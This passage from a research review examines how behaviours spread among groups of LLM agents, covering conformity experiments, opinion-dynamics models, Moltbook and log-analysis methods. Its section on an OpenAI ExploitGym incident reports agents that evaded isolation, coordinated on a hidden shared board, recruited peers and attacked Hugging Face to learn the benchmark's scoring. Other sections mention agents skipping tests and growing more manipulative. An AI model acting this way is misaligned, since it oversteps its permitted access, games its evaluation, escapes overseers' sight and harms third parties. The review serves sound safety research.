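A model that answers in one word has no room to write out its reasoning. *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that when 12 models were asked to reason step by step first, they adopted the wrong answer of unanimous peers 6.7% of the time instead of 13.3%. Most effects of the group labels also disappeared.

Resisting wrong peers is useful only if agents still listen to correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model that was wrong accepted the correct answer from its peers. Five instructions meant to make models more independent or more careful all had a drawback. The strongest made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers but accept 15.3 points fewer of their peers' corrections. Reasoning improved both measures, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work the answer out.

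| Exam subjects | Keeps its right answer against wrong peers: without, with reasoning | Accepts a right answer from its peers: without, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer can be worked out | 70.7%, 77.9% | 62.9%, 72.5% |
| Answer has to be recalled | 76.3%, 77.1% | 57.9%, 56.7% |

On the hard science questions, which these models could rarely solve, reasoning was another trade-off. It raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 4.7 points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 10 points.

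Other experiments suggest the opposite. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents answer exam questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, groups of five reached 0.983 with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode and 0.911 with Qwen2.5-7B, which has no such mode. However, these are different models, and Qwen3-8B was right 87% of the time on its own, compared with 56% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the Qwen3-8B agents had more reason to agree.

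A comparison within each model is more informative. When agents reread only their own answers, agreement reached 0.920 for the thinking model and 0.879 for the other. Reading peers' answers therefore added 0.063 for the thinking model, about twice the 0.032 it added for the other. This comparison still does not distinguish yielding to a majority from recognising a good argument.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models asked to choose the better of two answers after reading a false claim that most people preferred the wrong one. Reasoning models resisted the false claim better than ordinary models on factual questions but no better on matters of preference, and even the strongest, DeepSeek-R1, became much less accurate. In its written reasoning, it often assessed the answers independently at first, then gradually changed the criteria until they supported the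 majority.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, observed something similar when models faced a user's opinion instead of their peers'. Reasoning generally made the models less likely to end up agreeing with the user, but they sometimes used one-sided arguments or faulty calculations to justify agreeing. An operator who reads an agent's reasoning may therefore find a plausible argument for a habit that the agent actually copied from others.

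These results suggest that reasoning protects an agent when it lets the agent check a behaviour without relying on its peers. Many quirks can't be checked this way. There is no right pet phrase or table layout, so a reasoning agent may copy these as readily as any other agent. For the testing shortcut, running all the tests would probably protect an agent better than thinking about whether to run them.

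### Agents with positions of their own

In the voter model, agents can only adopt behaviours that a neighbour already shows. Models in which agents average their opinions have a similar limit, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. This remains true in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where each agent also keeps some attachment to its own first opinion.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models can move outside the range of their starting estimates. Three agents read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. Over five rounds, each agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbour, and revised its estimates. In one case, the probability of the correct disease, Covid, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started that high. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of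 the correct disease exceeded every agent's starting value by more than ten percentage points in 77% of 30 runs. The figure was 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

To explain it, Pokharel and Dantu gave each agent a hidden anchor, an opinion of its own that keeps pulling it whatever its neighbour reports:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion).

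α is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and β is the strength of the anchor's. If all agents are at 60%, the neighbour's term is zero. With an anchor at 95% and a β of 0.34, the average estimate for Llama, the next opinion is 60% + 0.34 × 35%, or about 72%.

The anchors give the formula more freedom to fit the data, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted it to two runs and tested it on a third. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with about 5% for the averaging models. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did much worse. Clear support for hidden anchors comes from one model on one task. The anchors were also estimated from the agents' answers, and nobody has found them inside the model. Agents might instead become more confident because another agent agrees with them, which would also push opinions beyond their starting range.

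He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that averaging describes some discussions well. Five agents exchanged short messages for 20 rounds about what a fictional person named Noah was like. Simple averaging fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large worst. When the agents could still see their first opinion, they gave it a weight of only 2% to 18%, depending on the model.

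The difference between the two tasks may explain the different results. Training gives a model information about diseases, and so an opinion it can return to, but no information about Noah. The prompt in the Noah discussions also told agents to combine the others' messages with their own opinions, which is close to an instruction to average them. An operator can therefore expect anchors mainly for habits on which training has given the model an opinion. If the anchor favours the quirk, agents will drift towards the quirk even without a seed.

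### Can a probability stand in for reasoning?

One could argue that an agent's reasons don't matter for predicting spread. An agent adopts the quirk with some probability in any given situation, however it arrives at its decision. An operator could measure that probability for every situation and simulate the network with random draws. The simulation would treat a careful reasoner and a blind imitator alike if their probabilities were the same.

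For a single decision by an agent without memory, this is correct, provided the measurement records everything the agent reads. Baumann and Starnini predicted whole cascades in this way. A simple formula can sometimes replace the full table of probabilities. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that each peer with the majority's answer independently wins over a dissenting agent with probability a. When nearly all agents agree, t rounds with k peers each then reduce the remaining disagreement to about (1 − a)ᵏᵗ of its earlier level, so four peers for one round should have the same effect as one peer for four rounds. In their tests, combinations of k and t with the same product led to similar levels of agreement, usually within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the match was best after several rounds.

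The measured rates nevertheless depended on circumstances the formula leaves out. On one exam, the average rate per peer fell from 9.6% in groups of five to 2.1% in groups of thirty. In groups of ten working on mathematical problems, agents with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority's answer 79% of the time, while agents with a correct answer switched to a wrong majority's answer only 24% of the time. If the adoption probability were the same in both cases, errors would spread as easily as corrections.

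Averages over many situations can also mislead. Hussain and Nielbo's models always gave their most likely answer, so 22.8% is the share of questions on which a model gave in, not the chance that an agent gives in on a particular question. If ten copies of one model read the same question and the same wrong answers from peers, all ten give in or none does. The chance that all ten give in on a randomly chosen question is then 22.8%, whereas independent draws would put it below one in a million. Simulating identical agents with an average probability can therefore seriously understate the risk of a sudden takeover.

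Memory makes the table of situations much larger. If an agent reads nine reports before each task and remembers how many contained the shortcut on each of its last five tasks, it has 100,000 possible histories, and testing each one 200 times would take 20 million runs. An operator therefore has to guess which parts of the history matter. Visible behaviour may not be enough to guide this guess, since two agents with the same habit can differ internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents which yield to a majority can keep traces of their original premise in the model's internal state. These traces were strong in Qwen3.5-4B, which rarely gave in, but almost absent in Llama, which gave in 90% of the time. An agent that keeps its old premise might return to its earlier behaviour sooner, though the experiment did not test this.

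Agents that argue can also give one another new reasons to adopt a behaviour. The first agent to skip the full tests may give no reason, the second may say that the tests take too long, and the third may cite a case where they found nothing. Each new reader then sees a stronger case for the shortcut than the last reader did, even if the number of agents using it stays the same. A response curve measured on the first day would miss this change. Repeating the measurement with reports from the current week would show whether the curve has moved.

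Agents can also change the task. An agent that doubts the shortcut might run all the tests and post the failures, ask the orchestrator for a ruling, or write a rule into the shared instructions. If an experiment records only whether an agent skips the tests, each of these responses counts as not adopting the shortcut, just as carrying on as before does. But a new rule could end the shortcut in every agent at once, or make it permanent if the rule is badly worded.

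## How behaviour has spread in working groups of AI agents

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a fixed question and a fixed set of peers, whereas agents doing open-ended work choose what to read, ask one another for help and hand out tasks. The best-documented case of behaviour spreading among such agents began with agents that were not supposed to be in contact.

### The shared board at OpenAI

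In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method. Some agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way round them and discovered that they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their work.

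In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how this happened from the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Any agent that found the board could read everything on it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, and more arrived as OpenAI started further batches. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that founded the board suggested looking for data on Hugging Face, but this remained a side project for almost two days. Early on 11 July, another agent showed that an attack worked. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90% within the day. The board had 533 active agents in that period,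 and late arrivals usually joined in very quickly.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. This rarely stopped them. One agent noted that its task was impossible and continued: "peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused entirely, and a few that avoided particular steps. They conclude that agents joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. An AI model also sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, though the investigators had no time to check its work closely. An agent could have several reasons, including these:

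| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Access that the whole group could use | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Some agents acted as coordinators and divided the work into "lanes". The busiest coordinator on the board sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. But only a quarter of the joiners cited an assignment, so assignments probably explain who did what better than why agents joined.

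Persuasion mattered most when joining required a sacrifice. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Some agents hesitated, then agreed after others argued that the results would help hundreds of their peers. Volunteers often ended their own runs by taking part, which left few active examples for other agents to copy.

The fall in participation doesn't show whether agents would have abandoned the attack by themselves. One coordinator seemed to disengage when it found nothing in its line of enquiry. But many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

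### Why a shared board acts as a hub

A shared board takes the orchestrator's place at the centre of the star. A group of 1,200 agents would need 719,400 two-way links to read one another directly. With a board, 1,200 links are enough, and every agent is two steps from every other.

Unlike an orchestrator, a board can show many behaviours at once, and it keeps posts after their authors have stopped running. Such a post acts as a committed agent until somebody deletes it. Agents that found the OpenAI board after 13 July picked up a message-signing method from first-wave agents.

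Because all the agents had the same access, the first adopter's position hardly mattered. The board's founder proposed looking at Hugging Face, but most agents joined only after another agent succeeded. The choice of board mattered more. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier, but far fewer used it.

An operator's map of the intended links can miss the most important one. In OpenAI's design, the agents had no neighbours, so any ranking by degree would have scored them all zero. Shared caches, package stores and log folders belong on the map if agents can both write to and read from them.

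### Why random copying does not explain the attack

Suppose 533 agents all read one another and copy without bias, and 20% of them start with a quirk. The quirk then spreads to 90% of the agents only 22% of the time. When it does, it takes about 340 updates per agent on average, which is too many for one day unless agents reconsider their work every few minutes.

A strong bias towards the attack could explain the fast rise, but a constant bias could not explain the two slow days before it. The attack became more attractive when an agent showed that it worked. The rise isn't clear evidence of complex contagion either, because late arrivals saw a working method and hundreds of participants at the same time.

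A single objection could also outweigh the majority. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan. Under random copying, one agent among hundreds has almost no influence, but here the first agent had asked for objections and accepted the reason it received.

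The agents also had much in common before they met. About 95% of those in the attack ran the same internal OpenAI model, and those that looked for a way round their tasks usually had impossible ones. The figure of over 90% covers only agents that had found the board. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Similar agents with the same problem may well draw the same conclusion from the same post without imitating one another.

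### Conventions on the board

Copying is easier to recognise in habits that have little to do with the task. The first message on the main board began with "zz", and agents consistently began later messages the same way. The messages that Wijk and colleagues quote from the earlier board lack this prefix, so the agents are unlikely to have each thought of it independently. Here the first adopter did set the pattern for everyone, but as in the naming game, agents probably also had a reason to match, because others might overlook a message without the prefix.

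On the evening of 9 July, an agent created an inbox on the board, a folder where others could leave it messages, but none ever did. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and created its own inbox. Wijk and colleagues think it invented the idea independently. About eight hours after that, a third agent created an inbox, and within about seven minutes a fourth had looked at it and decided in its reasoning to use "this new convention". This is the earliest clear case of copying they found. A list of inboxes by date would have made the first agent look like the source of all the others.

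### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, and by early February they had written hundreds of thousands of posts. They mostly came across one another through the feed of new posts. Fewer than 1% of conversations went beyond one layer of replies, and only 2.9% of interactions between pairs of agents were mutual.

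In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs of convergence in the first two weeks. For each of 90 larger communities, they grouped the posts by meaning, chose the tightest group and took the ten posts nearest its centre. A language model judged that these posts clearly followed a template in 91% of the communities, and the templates differed between communities.

This is weak evidence that agents copied one another, because ten posts chosen for their similarity are likely to look alike whatever the rest of the community does. The differences between communities may also have existed from the start, since 85% of the agents were active in only one. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of agent communities to sorting, in which a community attracts agents that already write in a similar way.

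Feng and colleagues also found that an agent's posts were less similar to its description of itself after its most popular post. The average similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. But agents' posts generally became less similar to their descriptions during their first five days, so popularity may not have been the cause.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used comparisons that deal with this problem. They tested whether agents moved towards their own highly rated posts and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the calculation with the ratings shuffled at random. The results were almost the same, so the ratings seemed to have no influence.

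To test whether agents influenced one another, the researchers compared what each agent wrote before and after it commented on another agent's post. If the agent had learned from that post, its later writing should have been more similar to the post. As a baseline, they made the same comparison with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. On average, agents moved no closer to the posts they had commented on, in either meaning or wording. The method could still miss a small habit, such as a pet phrase, or influence from posts that an agent read without commenting.

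Only a handful of agents on Moltbook held influential positions each day, and none held one for long. New phrases kept appearing and old ones disappearing, so the vocabulary never settled as it would in the voter model once one behaviour had taken over.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from the agents rather than from people prompting them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) judged this from the timing of posts, because agents normally wake at regular intervals but a person can prompt one at any time. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted so irregularly that human prompting seemed likely. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as the agents' supposed new religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, irregular timing can have other causes, and the signs of human involvement that Li looked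 for in the posts' content did not match the timing.

An agent that posts regularly may still be under human influence. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), owners said they shaped the material and direction of posts rather than controlling each one. Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. If one owner gives the same file to dozens of agents, those agents will share habits even if none of them reads the others' posts.

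### Anti-social traits after competitive games

Controlled tests can separate some of these causes. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three language models play games in which each player could cooperate with the others or exploit them. The players talked before each of five rounds. Before and after the game, one player answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

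In one condition, all three players had the same neutral instructions to compete. In the other, one opponent had instructions to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including lies. The table shows how much the neutral player's score for Machiavellianism changed, in percentage points:

| Model | All three neutral | One kind and one malicious opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 |
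| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

DeepSeek's score rose by 14 points without a malicious player, so the game itself probably causes part of the change. The difference between the two columns gives a better estimate of the malicious player's effect, and it is 30 points for Llama, 11 for DeepSeek and one for each of the other two. It is still only an estimate, because the second condition also adds a cooperative player. No model played alone against fixed moves, which would have shown the game's effect without influence from other models.

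Repeating the neutral instructions at every turn made the result worse for Llama, whose score rose by 45 points, possibly because those instructions told it to be a competitive player. The score rose by only 4 points when the repeated message also included statements of traits the model had shown before the game. An operator who wants to protect agents from their peers should therefore check that the reminder names the behaviour to preserve. The experiment measured answers to a questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether the players would behave differently in later work or return to normal in a new conversation.

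### Preferences that pass through evaluators

Agents can also influence one another by judging each other's work. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) tested this with three copies of DeepSeek-chat, each of which could answer in five styles, such as step by step or with evidence. An evaluator compared two of an agent's answers, and that agent became slightly more likely to use the winning style and slightly less likely to use the losing one. When evaluating, one agent had instructions to favour structure, another had instructions to favour evidence, and the third had neutral instructions.

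Liu used a coefficient to measure how far the agent's mix of styles had moved after 20 rounds, relative to where it started. The average for each of the six pairings of evaluator and agent ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The coefficient measures only the size of the move, not whether it was towards the evaluator's preference. Evaluators that tossed a coin moved the agents by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.20 for real evaluators, but this difference could be due to chance. In a second comparison, coin tosses moved the agents slightly more than real evaluators did.

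Liu reports that the influence died out in a chain, where each agent evaluated only the next, but grew when all three evaluated one another. The evidence for both findings is thin. For the chain, Liu multiplied the coefficients of three steps and got about 0.013. Any three numbers between 0.14 and 0.30 have a small product, so a small result was almost certain. In the fully connected group, the agents came to rely more on particular styles, but the entropy of their mix of styles, which measures how even the mix is, fell by less than 2%.

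The stability test has a similar weakness. Liu treats a fully connected network as unstable if the largest eigenvalue of the table of coefficients is above 1, meaning repeated influence amplifies a small shift. The table gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any positive coefficients between agents push the eigenvalue above 1, as Liu acknowledges. The eigenvalue was about 1.39 with real evaluators and 1.19 with coin tosses.

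A committee of three evaluators that decided by majority reduced the coefficient by about 69%. This reduction is better evidence of real influence, because a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss and would leave the drift unchanged. But the experiments used only two to four repetitions, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that ideas that prompt agents to pass them on can spread through small groups, but that a brief warning made agents almost immune.

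### Telling copying from a common cause in logs

An operator who finds the same shortcut in many agents can start by checking the order in which they adopted it. If most of them started within an hour of a model update, the update is more likely the cause. If adoption moved from one agent to its readers and then to their readers, copying is more plausible. Order alone is not enough to identify the cause, as the board's inboxes show. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) treats the earliest Moltbook post with a phrase as the source of all later ones, a method that would also count independent inventions as copies.

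The next step is to check what each agent had read before it adopted the shortcut. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination* does this with a Cox model, a statistical method for analysing how long something takes to happen. Whenever an agent adopts a phrase, the model compares how often that agent had already been exposed to it with the exposure counts of agents that have not yet adopted it. Comparing agents at the same moment removes the effect of anything that changes equally for all of them, such as a new model version, but not the effect of causes that apply only to some agents.

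*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) names two problems in studies of human networks: similar people tend to be connected, and the platform decides what each of them sees. The first could also arise in a software project, where agents that work on slow tests may read one another's reports and also be more likely to skip tests.

A comparison group can separate these effects. The simplest version is a set of identical agents that do the same tasks with an empty folder. Since ordinary reports can hold a shortcut back, it is better to let the comparison agents read the same reports with every trace of the shortcut edited out. Suppose that 100 agents produce these results, where a first use is the first time that an agent takes the shortcut and only tasks up to that point count:

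| Agents | Tasks | First uses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not yet read a report with the shortcut | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Had read a report with the shortcut | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Copies of the second group that read edited reports | 300 | 24 | 8% |

The third row shows that most of the fivefold difference in adoption between agents that had read about the shortcut and those that hadn't comes from the kind of work they do. Copying accounts for at most a small part, and the remaining two percentage points could easily be chance. The operator would need about 3,200 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, compared with 140 for the difference between 2% and 10%.

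The comparison group is most important where agents share a board, because almost every agent there has seen the behaviour before adopting it and the first row of the table would be nearly empty. In the OpenAI incident, agents that worked on ExploitGym without finding the board could serve as a comparison, though an imperfect one, since agents with impossible tasks were more likely to go looking and find it. The operator also has to check the logs for contact between the comparison agents, because OpenAI's agents shared a board even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.
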